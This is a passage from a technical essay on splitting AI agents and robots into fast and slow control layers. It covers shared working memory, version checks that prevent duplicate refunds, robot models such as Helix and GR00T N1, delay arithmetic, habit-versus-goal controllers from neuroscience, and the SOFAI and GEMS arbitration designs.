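- "Hospital" means that it took Bill's name from the message and looked him up in its own memory.

He and Wu's main model has 6.9 million parameters, and its modules can communicate only through a workspace. In this model, the answer was the "hospital" kind in 97% of cases. Another trained model barely used its broadcast. Two others differed only in their training data, yet one passed on finished answers while the other combined the message with its own knowledge. Measuring accuracy or cutting the connection could not distinguish those two models.

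Testers can use a simpler version on a text record because they can read what each entry contains. They could change the delivery date in working memory from 12 days ago to 90 days ago and rerun the refund request. If the executive still pays the refund, it is not using the date.

### Limiting what gets in

The working memory of an agent built on a language model has to fit into the model's input, so its size is limited, like that of ACT-R's buffers and unlike that of Soar's working memory. Even when everything fits, irrelevant entries cost money and can mislead the model. In Shang's design, when the store exceeds a token limit, the agent copies useful lessons into long-term memory and replaces the detailed history with a summary. A summary may omit a version number or change "asked for a refund" to "received a refund", so the shop should summarise only the conversation and leave the typed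 fields unchanged.

The neuroscientists O'Reilly and Frank proposed a model in which the prefrontal cortex holds the contents of working memory behind a gate that controls what enters. *Cognitive Control of Working Memory* explains that the gate is closed by default, which protects the contents from distraction. The basal ganglia, which include the striatum, learn when to open it. If a gating decision leads to success, a dopamine signal makes the same decision more likely in future. The gate has to balance stability against flexibility, so that memory keeps what it needs without going out of date.

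The brain also needs to store each item in the right place and retrieve it at the right time. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (2024) describes a task in which people see letters and numbers one at a time and judge whether each matches the stored item of the same kind. A new number must replace the old one without disturbing the letter. An input gate therefore controls what enters memory and at which "address", while an output gate controls which stored item affects the response.

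Neuroscientists have not settled whether the brain works this way. *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI* reports activity in the basal ganglia when people repeatedly updated their working memory. Contrary to an earlier study, it found no evidence that the striatum was involved in opening the gate. *Computational models of basal-ganglia pathway functions* describes a rival model in which the basal ganglia also help hold the contents of working memory.

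Shared working memory should have rules for both writing and reading. A refund agent should keep the stored delivery date unless the order database supplies a new one, even if the customer mentions others. Each step should also read only what it needs. The step that writes the reply needs the refund amount but not an internal note about suspected fraud.

Learning from results what the gate should admit is harder. O'Reilly and Frank's model has to begin with random choices about what to store, which is too risky for a shop handling live payments. Language-model agents have not adopted this kind of learning, and *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* lists the ability to learn from outcomes which kinds of content to admit as a missing feature of agents with a workspace. The shop could start with handwritten rules and test any learned replacement on past cases.

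### Expiry and long context windows

Old entries can mislead an agent even when the memory has room for them. BrainMem gives each learned guideline a usefulness score that falls over time, and deletes guidelines with low scores. Gradual decay suits general advice, but an order status should expire as soon as the order changes, because it is then wrong. A stock level might expire after five minutes because it changes often, while the price the customer paid can stay until the case closes.

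A separate working memory is still useful when a language model's context window (the amount of text it can take as input) is long enough to hold the entire history of a refund case, because a long window doesn't establish who owns a fact or when it stops being true. The history might contain "not refunded" from a database lookup, "refunded" from a later one, and "I never got my refund" from the customer. A capable model will usually identify the correct status, but nothing in the window prevents a mistake.

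The window also contains only what the program put there at the last call, so if the order changes a second later, the text stays the same. The two layers do not share a window, since the refund script runs as ordinary code and the classifier is a separate model. They need a common record with rules that a program can enforce.

### A fast talker and a slow reasoner

When two layers run at the same time, one may read an entry before the other has finished updating it. Google DeepMind's Talker-Reasoner design (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024, *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow*) splits a conversational agent into a Talker, which answers the user, and a Reasoner, which plans, calls tools and writes its beliefs about the user to memory. To keep replies quick, the Talker normally uses the latest stored beliefs without waiting for the Reasoner, even though they may be out of date. Both parts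 used the same model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the Reasoner was slower because it took more steps.

Christakopoulou and colleagues tried the design in a sleep coach. The Reasoner filled in fields for the user's sleep problem, goals, habits, obstacles and bedroom, and recorded whether the coaching was in the understanding, goal-setting or planning phase. The Talker waited for the Reasoner only in the planning phase.

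In one conversation, the user asked for a plan to deal with noise and light. The stored phase was still "understanding", so the Talker answered at once with a generic list that included curtains, earplugs and a white-noise machine. The user then asked for a more step-by-step plan, with resources. By then the Reasoner had changed the phase to "planning", so the Talker waited and passed on the Reasoner's answer, which included video links. Christakopoulou and colleagues call a premature answer like the first a "snap judgement". Their rule for preventing it is that the Talker waits when the phase is "planning", but the Talker reads the phase from the same memory that may be out of date.

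The case study consists of sample conversations. Christakopoulou and colleagues did not measure how much time the design saved, compare it with a single agent, or test whether users slept better. They suggested two extensions, a Talker that recognises when a question needs the Reasoner and several Reasoners that each write to a different part of memory. The second would give each part of memory a single writer, though the Talker could still read it before it was updated.

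### Two refunds for one kettle

A premature answer about curtains does little harm, but a premature payment is harder to undo. Suppose a customer sends a long message about a cracked kettle and the executive starts working on it. Half a minute later, the customer sends a second message, "Kettle arrived cracked, refund please", which the fast layer can handle. The table follows both layers, first without version numbers and then with them. (The times are illustrative.)

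| Time | Without version numbers | With version numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:05 | Executive copies "not refunded" into working memory | Executive copies "not refunded, version 7" |
| 10:00:32 | Executive pays £35 | Executive marks the order "refund pending" in the database, which makes it version 8, then pays £35 |
| 10:00:35 | Script reads "not refunded" | Script reads "not refunded, version 7" |
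| 10:00:36 | Script pays another £35 | Script tries to mark version 7 "refund pending", and the database refuses because the order is now at version 8 |
| 10:00:40 | Executive writes "refunded" to working memory | Executive records the refund in the database, which makes it version 9, and copies this to working memory |

Without version numbers, the customer gets £70. Both layers followed the refund rules, but the executive did not update working memory until eight seconds after it paid. With version numbers, the script rereads the order after the refusal, finds a pending refund and tells the customer that the money is on its way.

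The repair works only if the database compares the version and changes the status in a single step. If the script did these separately, the executive could mark the order in between. The script must also check against the order database, because its copy in working memory may be out of date. If both layers try to mark version 7 at the same moment, the database accepts one request and refuses the other. If the payment then fails, the order stays marked "refund pending", which stops the fast layer from trying again until the executive has investigated.

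Hearsay-II's designers faced a similar problem because they wanted its specialists to run at the same time on several processors. *Parallelism in AI Problem Solving* (Fennell and Lesser, 1975) describes two solutions. One was a lock, which kept other programs away from part of the blackboard while one program worked on it. Locking also slowed other operations. In the paper's measurements, for example, reading a field took 0.31 milliseconds without locking and 2.03 milliseconds with it. If the executive locked the kettle order while it reasoned, the script would have to wait up to 40 seconds.

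Their other solution was to let a program tag the entries it was relying on and keep working. If another program changed one of those entries, the system sent a warning. Before writing anything, the first program briefly locked the tagged entries and checked for warnings. The version check likewise lets both layers reason freely and confirm their assumptions only when they are about to change something. The shop can protect its policy in the same way by also including the policy's version number in each payment request. A script written before the free replacement lids became available can then no longer issue a refund under the old policy.

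## Setting speeds and connections between layers in robots

A version number can protect a payment because the script loses nothing by rereading the order, but a robot often has no time for such a check. Suppose the shop installs a robot arm to lift returned kettles from a conveyor belt onto a bench. While a slow layer works out which object is the kettle, the belt carries the kettle further along. The designer has to choose how often each layer runs, what the slow layer sends to the fast one, and how old that signal may be when the fast layer uses it.

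### Three-layer control

Many early mobile robots built a model of their surroundings, planned a route through it and then moved. By then, the surroundings might have changed. In 1986 Rodney Brooks proposed doing without the central model. His robots had several layers of simple behaviours that all ran at once, each with its own path from sensors to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. A higher layer could override a lower one by replacing its inputs or blocking its outputs. If the higher layer failed, the robot still avoided obstacles.

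The layers shared no map. A behaviour could hold a few values or run a timer, but mostly the robot sensed the world again instead of remembering it. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) describes a similar "simple reactive agent", which follows condition-action rules and has no memory.

Such a robot copes badly when the right action depends on what has already happened. A kettle on the bench looks the same before and after inspection. In the 1990s several groups therefore put planning back on top of the fast behaviours, with a layer in between to keep track of progress. Erann Gat, who built one of these systems, distinguished the layers in 1998 by what each may remember:

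| Layer | Job | What it may remember | In the kettle arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Runs fast loops from sensors to motors | Almost nothing, and only briefly | Keeps the gripper above the kettle |
| Sequencer | Starts and stops those loops, and responds when one fails | The past | The last grasp slipped, so try the handle |
| Planner | Searches for a course of action | Predictions about the future | Clear the kettles before the next delivery |

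The controller has the strictest limit because a remembered position may be wrong by the time it reaches the motors. Bonasso and colleagues used the same three layers in 3T, a design they described in 1997 after trying it on several robots. In 3T the planner gave the sequencer a plan to carry out, whereas in Gat's system, ATLANTIS, the sequencer had control and called the planner for advice.

Engineers wrote most of this software by hand. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a language instruction into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) explains that developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on robot data. These models give robots broad knowledge, but they are large and slow, so developers again face the question of dividing control into layers.

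### Helix and Helix 02

*Helix*, an announcement from the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes two networks that together control a robot's upper body. The slow one, System 2, is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Seven to nine times a second, it turns the latest camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and the user's command into a single vector (a list of numbers), which it writes to shared memory. The fast network, System 1, has 80 million parameters. It reads the newest vector and camera image 200 times a second, and each time sets targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head.

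System 1 never waits for System 2. Google DeepMind's Talker also answered from whatever its Reasoner had last written, but Figure trained its networks for the delay by offsetting their inputs in time by the same amount as on the real robot. Figure also trained both networks together, so errors in the movements changed what System 2 learned to put into the vector.

A year later, Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* extended the design to the whole body. System 1 now also receives images from cameras in the palms and signals from touch sensors in the fingertips, and sets targets for every joint. A new network beneath it, System 0, runs 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced while its joints follow those targets. Balance needs a faster loop because actions such as lifting a stack of plates change it immediately. System 0 has 10 million parameters and learned in simulation from more than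 1,000 hours of human motion. According to Figure, it replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code.

Helix 02's three layers do not match Gat's. System 0 and System 1 both do a controller's work, and no layer is explicitly assigned to remember which steps are done. Figure says the robot keeps track of its task for minutes at a time but does not explain which network does this.

In the main demonstration, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen. It carries out 61 actions in four minutes without human help, including closing a drawer with its hip because its hands are full. This shows that the system can complete a long and varied task, but Figure does not report how many attempts it made, how often the robot failed, or how it does in other kitchens. The original Helix announcement mentions systematic tests with thousands of unfamiliar objects but gives no success rate.

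A video also doesn't show that the layers caused the success, since a single network trained on the same data might have done as well. A controlled comparison would run the same robot in the same kitchen perhaps 100 times each with the full system, with System 2's vector frozen after the first second, and with a single network of similar size. If freezing the vector made no difference, System 2 would only be passing on the command.

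### GR00T N1 and Gemini Robotics

NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) describes an open humanoid robot model with a similar split. A vision-language module runs at 10 Hz (ten times a second), and an action module produces motor commands at 120 Hz. NVIDIA trained the two together. The action module receives features for each part of the image and text instead of a single vector. NVIDIA took these features from a middle layer of the language model, which was faster and more successful than using the last layer.

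GR00T N1's action module receives the robot's joint positions directly but, unlike Helix's System 1, gets camera images only through the slow vision-language module. For this reason, *OpenHelix* (Cui, Ding et al., 2025) does not count GR00T N1 as a dual system. If a kettle rolled between two updates from the slow module, Helix's fast layer could respond to the next camera frame, while GR00T N1's would have to wait for the next update.

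A robot can also send commands much more often than it makes new decisions. GR00T N1 generates actions in batches of 16, called action chunks. At 120 commands a second, one chunk lasts 133 milliseconds.

*Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind model that also produces commands in chunks. Its large backbone runs in the cloud and responds in under 160 milliseconds, and a smaller decoder on the robot turns the response into movements. The robot receives 50 commands a second, but each chunk is based on an observation made about 250 milliseconds earlier, long enough for the robot to receive 12 commands. Kadam and Parsa point out that Google DeepMind did not describe how the two parts are connected or trained, so the model is little help in choosing how to connect the layers.

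### What the slow layer can send

The slow layer can send a sentence, a point in the camera image, or a learned signal such as Helix's vector.

| Signal | For the kettle arm | What a person can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "Lift the silver kettle by its handle" | Whether the instruction makes sense | Slow to generate, and vague about position |
| Image point | A dot on the handle | Whether the dot is on the right object | Wrong once the object or camera moves, unless the fast layer tracks it |
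| Learned vector | Several hundred numbers | Nothing without further experiments | Faults are hard to trace |

Sentences are the easiest connection between layers to inspect, but a language model has to generate them word by word. Zhang (2026), in *When to Ask for Help*, timed a slow model with 7 billion parameters on one graphics card. A one-sentence subgoal took 0.46 seconds, and a description of the scene followed by a plan took 2.15 seconds. In 0.46 seconds, a kettle on a belt moving at half a metre a second would travel 23 centimetres.

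The fast layer must also be able to follow the slow layer's instructions. When Zhang had the slow model rewrite a robot's instructions as subgoals, success fell by 13 percentage points on one set of simulated tasks and by 42 on another, compared with using the fast model alone. One likely reason is that the fast model was trained on differently worded instructions. Adding a step that undid unhelpful rewrites removed the loss on the second set, where the combined system and the fast model alone each succeeded in 48 of 100 attempts.

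A point in the image is more exact. *ABot-N1* (2026) describes a navigation robot whose slow model marks the next safe place to walk or drive, typically about 3 metres ahead indoors and 5 metres outdoors. It usually marks the destination too, once that is in view. The fast model receives these points, the image they were marked on and the current camera images, and plans the next five short movements. The fast model keeps steering towards the last points until the slow model sends new ones.

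This connection lets an engineer trace many faults to one layer. If the robot drives into a flower bed and the dot is there too, the slow model put the dot in the wrong place. If the dot is on the path, the fast model failed to follow it. For some tasks the slow model also writes out its reasoning, but the text does not prove what caused a movement. To find the cause, testers would have to change the text or move the dot and see whether the robot's path changes, much as He and Wu swapped messages between modules.

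Kadam and Parsa describe two systems that use other readable signals. In HAMSTER, the slow model draws a path for the gripper on the image, and in MolmoAct, a person can edit the planned path. A learned vector can carry information that is hard to draw or put into words, such as how to approach a fragile object, but a person inspecting it sees only numbers.

### How old the signal gets

If System 2 runs at 8 Hz, the fast layer uses each vector for 125 milliseconds before a new one arrives. In that time it sends 25 commands, and a kettle moving at 0.5 metres a second travels 6.25 centimetres. A gripper aimed at the kettle's old position could miss the handle.

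The image used to compute the vector is older than the vector itself. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) explains that, in robots that rely on the cloud, a returned signal describes the scene at the moment the camera recorded it. If System 2 takes the full 125 milliseconds to process an image, that image is 125 milliseconds old when the vector arrives and 250 milliseconds old when the next vector replaces it, by which time the kettle has moved 12.5 centimetres.

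How much a delay between the layers matters depends on what the slow layer sends. A quarter of a second can make "the handle is 40 centimetres to the left" wrong without affecting "pick up the kettle". The slow layer should therefore send information that changes slowly, and the fast layer should find the kettle's position from its own camera.

*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language-action models, including a later GR00T, with added delay in simulated tasks with moving targets. With targets moving at 0.1 metres a second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task, even though the target moves only 1 centimetre in that time. On another task, success fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%.

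They traced the losses to two causes. Old images hurt tasks that need precision, and pauses while the robot waits for the model hurt tasks that need continuous motion. Let $L$ be the delay in control steps and $H$ the number of actions that the robot carries out from each chunk. If the robot stops and waits for every new chunk, the average age of the image behind an action is

$$\frac{H-1}{2} + L$$

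steps. If it keeps moving and requests a new chunk as soon as the last one arrives, the average age is

$$\frac{3L-1}{2}$$

Suppose a step lasts 50 milliseconds, the delay is 100 milliseconds ($L = 2$) and the robot uses five actions per chunk when it waits ($H = 5$). If the robot waits, it acts on images that are 4 steps old on average, or 200 milliseconds, and it stands still for two steps in every seven. Continuous requests reduce the average age to 2.5 steps, or 125 milliseconds, and remove the pauses. But the robot calls the model every two steps instead of every seven, which is 3.5 times as often. With a delay of five steps, the two methods use equally old images, and continuous requests only prevent the pauses.

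### Human reflexes and grip

The human body also has fast and slow routes from sensing to movement. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, collect typical times:

| Response | Delay after the event |
|---|---|
| Stretch reflex through the spinal cord | About 30 ms |
| Tighter grip after an object starts to slip | 74 ± 9 ms |
| Fastest corrections guided by sight | About 100 ms or more |
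| Voluntary reaction | About 150 ms or more |

Helix's 5-millisecond cycle is the time between commands, while the 74 milliseconds for grip is the time from the slip to the stronger grip, so it does not follow that the robot reacts 15 times as fast. The robot's equivalent reaction time would include the delays in its sensors, network and motors, and Figure does not report it. Gemini Robotics takes 250 milliseconds to get from observation to action chunk, which is longer than a person's quick voluntary reaction even before any motor has moved.

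People tighten their grip on a slipping object before they are aware of the slip and without planning the correction. The response depends on touch, and it comes later and is weaker when experimenters numb the fingertips. In ACT-R, each rule takes about 50 milliseconds, so a response time of 74 milliseconds would leave time for one rule and no memory retrieval. A model of deliberate choice is therefore not suited to explaining this skill.

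Most robots lack a comparable loop. According to Zhang and Deng, their learned policies usually run at 5 to 50 Hz, in a layer above motor controllers that run at up to 1,000 Hz. Those controllers hold the joints at the positions they were given, which does not help when a kettle is sliding out of a correctly positioned gripper. Slipping also causes vibrations of hundreds of hertz, which a policy running at a camera's frame rate will miss. Helix 02 feeds data from its fingertip sensors into the 200 Hz layer, which is closer to how humans control grip, though Figure gives no measurements of how well it catches slips.

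The nervous system also combines its layers differently from Brooks's robots. Motor neurons in the spinal cord add up signals from the brain and the reflexes, so a reflex can adjust a voluntary movement without replacing it.

### Testing what the slow layer contributes

Cui and colleagues tested the parts of a dual system separately, using a simulated robot arm. The slow layer was LLaVA, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and the fast layer was a smaller policy with its own cameras. In each trial the robot received five tasks in a row, and the score was the average number it completed before failing. They also trained one version of the slow model to predict the robot's movements, so that it would use the images more.

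| Set-up | Standard instructions | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 3.27 | 1.42 |
| With the slow model | 3.30 | 1.72 |
| With extra training, signal up to 10 steps old | 3.45 | 2.26 |
| With extra training, signal up to 60 steps old | 3.44 | 2.20 |

The slow model helped considerably with unfamiliar wording but hardly at all with standard instructions. How often it ran made almost no difference. Tasks could last at most sixty steps, so in the last row the slow model ran only once per task.

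To find out why, Cui and colleagues looked for the words closest in meaning to the slow model's signal while a blue block moved to the left. Before the extra training, the signal mostly repeated the instruction, barely changed as the block moved, and was always closer to "right" than to "left". The images still helped at that stage, since removing them from the slow model cut the score from 3.45 to 1.77 in a smaller test. But a slow layer that sends the same signal throughout a task does not need to run eight times a second.

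Zhang found a similar tolerance in a different design. *Fast-in-Slow* (2025) describes a model in which the fast layer works inside the slow layer's network and receives a learned signal that the slow layer updates occasionally. Zhang trained this model on four simulated tasks and compared its actions with recorded demonstrations. Signals up to eight steps old did not increase the error, and updating every eighth step instead of every step cut the average computing time per step from 108 to 51 milliseconds. Replacing the signal with one from a different task raised the error by 11%, which shows that the fast layer was using it. However, the model failed when it had to control the simulated robot itself. In a recording, the next image always comes from a successful run, so a small mistake never leads to a worse position.

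### Separate networks or one

In *UniFS*, Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026) argue against keeping the layers in separate networks. The slow network's signal becomes outdated if it updates rarely, but the split saves little computing if it updates often. They also say separate networks are hard to train together, because corrections to the movements cannot easily flow back into the slow network.

The training objection does not apply to Helix or GR00T N1, whose makers trained both layers together. Joining two networks still requires care. When Cui and colleagues connected LLaVA to a fast policy that was already trained, the robot failed every task unless they first trained the connecting piece by itself. When they did, it completed the first task in 94–96% of trials.

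Training everything together can also do harm. Kadam and Parsa warn that attaching an untrained action module can damage what the vision-language model has already learned. Some developers therefore stop the action module's corrections from reaching that model, the opposite of what Sun and colleagues want. Cui and colleagues' results support some caution. With reworded instructions, their robot averaged 2.09 tasks when they trained only one added input symbol in LLaVA, and 1.74 when they adjusted more of the model.

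UniFS runs different parts of one vision-language model at different speeds. It divides the model's layers into five groups, which update every 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. The early groups, which are closest to the camera image, update most often, and the deeper ones reuse their last result between updates. A separate action module first makes a rough movement from the slow features and then refines it with the fast ones.

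On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, UniFS succeeded 98.3% of the time with an average computing time of 17.8 milliseconds, compared with 95.8% and 36.5 milliseconds for a version that ran every layer at every step. When Sun and colleagues changed only the layers' speeds, success dropped to 70.3%. Reversing the order in which the action module used the features raised it to 94.3%, and training each speed group to predict the movements raised it to 98.3%. On a real arm, UniFS picked up objects in 75% of attempts and stacked them in 60%, about the same as the version that ran every layer at every step.

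These results are good evidence that one network can save computing time, but they provide little evidence about drift. Objects in LIBERO stay where they are until the robot moves them, and Wen and colleagues note that a delay in such a scene mostly makes the task take longer. UniFS was also compared with a network that ran at a single speed, not with a two-network system given the same training.

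A separate fast layer should help most with moving objects, and Cui and colleagues have some evidence that it does. RoboFlamingo, a single large model, succeeded in every trial with still objects and in none with moving ones. The small policy they used as a fast layer succeeded in 82% of trials with still objects and between 46% and 84% with moving ones, depending on the direction of movement. But RoboFlamingo is an old model that relies on its last six images, which made it unusually sensitive to movement that wasn't in its training data. For the kettle arm, the useful test would compare UniFS with a two-network system of the same size, trained on the same data, on a task with a moving belt.

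## Deciding when control passes between the layers

A robot's slow layer can run at fixed intervals, whether or not the fast layer needs it. Each call to a refund agent's executive costs money, so the agent needs a rule for when to call it.

### A threshold for the refund agent

Let $p$ be the probability that the fast layer is right about a request, $q$ the probability that the executive would be right, $L$ the cost of a mistake, and $c$ the cost of consulting the executive. Acting alone costs $(1-p)L$ on average, and consulting costs $c + (1-q)L$. Acting alone is cheaper when

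$$p > q - \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose the classifier has to label a message as "damaged", "wrong item" or "unwanted". A wrong label sends the customer the wrong reply, which costs the shop £1 to sort out. Consulting the executive costs 2p, and the executive is right 97% of the time (all figures are illustrative). The threshold is then 0.97 − 0.02 = 0.95. Consulting costs 5p on average, whatever the classifier's confidence, while acting alone costs 1p at 99% confidence, 5p at 95% and 10p at 90%.

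The threshold can never rise above the executive's accuracy of 97%, because beyond that point the executive is more likely to be wrong than the fast layer. If a mistake cost £35, for example, the threshold would be 96.9%. Messages that confuse the classifier probably also confuse the executive more than average, so the shop should measure the executive's accuracy, $q$, on those messages. If the executive got only 90% of them right, the threshold would fall to 88%.

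### What overconfidence does to the rule

Suppose the classifier reports 98% confidence on 1,000 messages but labels only 900 correctly. All 1,000 pass the 95% threshold, so the classifier handles them alone, and its 100 mistakes cost £100. Consulting the executive for every message would have cost £50, with £20 for the calls and £30 for 30 mistakes.

Recorded cases can correct this if the classifier still gives higher scores to the messages it is more likely to get right. The shop looks up how often the classifier was right at each score and uses that figure as $p$. AnyS1 also sets its threshold from recorded cases, but the 95% agreement it requires is an average across all answers above the threshold. Answers just above the threshold may agree much less often, and the cost rule would hand those over.

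No threshold helps if the scores are unrelated to whether the answers are right. Zhang simulated two kinds of faulty estimate in a controller that could ask for help on about a quarter of its steps. Random noise in the estimate cut the controller's advantage over a fixed schedule from 4.9 percentage points to 1.3 but never removed it. Replacing the estimate with a random number on 30% of steps did little harm, but doing so on 80% eliminated the advantage. Zhang did not simulate an estimate that is always wrong in the same direction, such as one that customers have learned to fool.

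### Daw, Niv and Dayan's competing controllers

Animals also have to choose between a habit and a plan. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposes that the more certain system decides. Its model has two controllers that learn the same task. The goal-directed controller learns what each action leads to, for example that pressing a lever releases a food pellet and that going to the food tray then gets the pellet. It calculates an action's value by following these consequences. The habitual controller stores one number per action, the expected long-run reward, without recording what the reward is.

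Each controller also estimates how uncertain its values are. The model takes each action's value from the less uncertain controller, then picks an action at random, favoring higher values. Uncertainty here means not knowing the true value. If a lever gives a reward half the time and the animal knows this, the lever's value is certain even though the animal can't predict whether the next press will be rewarded.

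The goal-directed controller learns quickly because it applies each new experience to the whole chain of actions, but every step of the calculation adds some error. The habitual controller avoids those errors by looking up a stored number. It learns slowly, however, because the effect of a reward spreads back along the chain one action at a time. Both controllers gradually discount old experience in case the task has changed, so their estimates never become completely certain.

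These differences reproduce the results of devaluation tests in rats.

| Situation | Controller in charge in the model | Rats after devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Lever press, moderate training | Goal-directed, because it learns faster | Press less |
| Lever press, extensive training | Habitual, because the lever is two steps from the food and each step adds error | Keep pressing |
| Going to the food tray, extensive training | Goal-directed, because the tray is only one step from the food | Go less |
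| Two actions for two foods, extensive training | Goal-directed, because each action gets less practice | Respond less |

The model also allows each controller to take over if the other fails. This fits the striatum experiments described earlier and the finding that damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats ignore devaluation. The food-tray result is the weakest of the four, because it was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the normal rats with two groups with brain lesions.

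An agent that copied this model would save no thinking time because, as *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* points out, both controllers finish their calculations before the model compares them. That paper instead weighs speed against accuracy, which is closer to the refund rule. Daw and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the planner looks a few steps ahead and uses stored values for the rest whenever searching further would not be worth the effort.

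### Later evidence on habits

Some later work supports the model. The mice described earlier lost their sensitivity to devaluation with extra practice, as the model predicts. In people, *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* links goal-directed learning to greater resistance to habits. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* (2024) keeps the competition between controllers but tracks each one's recent prediction errors and favours the more reliable one.

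The main difficulty is that extra practice rarely produces habits in human experiments. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failed attempts to strengthen habits through longer training. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild shocks to their wrists. Some had six practice trials and others 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students, and counted how often they still pressed the pedal for that side. Longer practice did not make the habit stronger. Two of the other attempts compared one day of training with three, to replicate the only published experiment that had found the effect in people.

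Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, also failed to detect habit formation, using a test in which responding prevents the reward. Weak tests can also make goal-directed behavior look like habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that if a procedure does not make the reward unwanted enough, people who keep working for it may still be pursuing a goal. These findings don't show that people lack habits, since everyday habits have years of repetition behind them and laboratory tests may be too insensitive to detect the effect of a few days of practice.

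Another objection is that habits may not store a value at all. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) notes that psychologists traditionally define a habit as a response to a situation, independent of any outcome. In some newer theories, repetition alone builds habits. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) cites evidence that dopamine in one part of the striatum signals how unexpected an action was rather than how unexpected a reward was. The refund script resembles this kind of habit because it stores no value that would fall if refunds stopped being useful. *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) questions whether goals and habits compete, and argues that they work together in a hierarchy.

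### SOFAI's separate monitor

SOFAI (short for Slow and Fast AI) has a third component that decides whether to accept the fast answer. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* describes its steps:

1. The fast solver attempts every problem and reports its confidence.
2. The monitor judges whether the answer is good enough, using the answer itself, the stated confidence, the solver's past record and a quality threshold. It accepts the answer if it is good enough or if there is no time to run the slow solver.
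3. If the answer falls short and the task needs a fully correct one, the monitor calls the slow solver.
4. If a partly correct answer would do, the monitor calls the slow solver only when the expected gain outweighs the extra cost.

Between problems, the monitor can also replay past cases using only the slow solver. If the slow solver would have done better, the monitor calls it more often in future. This could expose an overconfident refund classifier, because the shop would be checking cases that never triggered a hand-off.

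In one test, SOFAI had to cross a grid with hidden penalties to reach an unknown goal. The table gives averages over ten grids, with 500 routes on each.

| Solver | Steps | Penalty | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast only | 21.6 | 622 | 26 |
| Slow only | 11.5 | 208 | 236 |
| SOFAI | 16.3 | 156 | 100 |

In the article's table, SOFAI had the lowest penalty, but the slow solver found shorter routes and the fast solver took less time. The table therefore doesn't support the article's claim that SOFAI did better than either solver on all three measures. Results also varied widely between routes. SOFAI alternated between the solvers for about the first 150 routes and then relied mostly on the fast one, which chooses moves from stored experience.

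In a second test, SOFAI solved 600 planning problems. The fast solver was Plansformer, a language model trained to write plans, and the slow solver was one of two conventional planners, FastDownward or LPG. The monitor checked each plan with a validator instead of using confidence. The validator simulated the plan and counted how many goals it met.

| Planner | Solved (%) | Solved with a shortest plan (%) | Average seconds |
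|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer | 70.8 | 68.0 | 2.21 |
| FastDownward | 76.2 | 76.2 | 17.07 |
| LPG | 100 | 45.5 | 0.66 |
| SOFAI with FastDownward | 84.3 | 81.0 | 8.72 |
| SOFAI with LPG | 100 | 76.2 | 2.44 |

When SOFAI combined Plansformer, its fast solver, with FastDownward, a slower planner, it solved more problems than either did alone and took half as long as FastDownward. LPG, used as the slow solver instead, solved every problem on its own and was three times as fast as Plansformer. Adding Plansformer to LPG produced shorter plans but took longer than LPG alone, so a designer should time both layers before deciding which one goes first.

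### An arbiter that imitates people

*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced GEMS, a simulated person for games and virtual worlds. GEMS has a habit controller, a goal controller and an arbiter. The habit controller looks for a familiar cue and retrieves the associated action, such as fixing one's hair after getting one's hands wet. The goal controller uses a language model to propose three actions, predict their consequences and score how well each serves the goal. It scores the habitual action in the same way.

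The arbiter then gives each action a total score $U$ and picks the highest:

$$U = wQ + (1-w)H, \qquad w = \rho(1-F)$$

$Q$ is the action's value for the goal and $H$ is the strength of the habit, both between 0 and 1. The weight $w$ depends on $\rho$, the simulated person's usual preference for goals, and on $F$, which rises with stress, tiredness and mental load.

Suppose someone with $\rho = 0.7$ is cleaning the house (the figures are illustrative). Wiping the table has a goal value of 0.8 and no habit strength, while sitting on the sofa has a goal value of 0.2 and a habit strength of 0.7. If the person is calm ($F = 0$), wiping scores 0.56 and sitting scores 0.35. If they are tired ($F = 0.5$), the scores are 0.28 and 0.53, so they sit down. This part of the formula models habit slips, in which an old response persists after the goal has changed.

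Bao and colleagues wanted GEMS to seem human, which included getting distracted when a person would. In one run, a tired character told to deep-clean the house began by sitting on the sofa and later stopped organising a bookshelf to read one of the books. Participants found GEMS more human-like than a version without habits in 35 of 53 comparisons of written behaviour and 28 of 41 comparisons of videos. They chose GEMS over real human behaviour 43% of the time for written behaviour and 46% for videos.

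Giving goals more weight generally made the characters more efficient. A refund agent should therefore not copy $F$. If an unusual number of complaints arrives, relying more on habit would speed up replies just when the old procedure is most likely to be wrong.

### When asking for help is worth it

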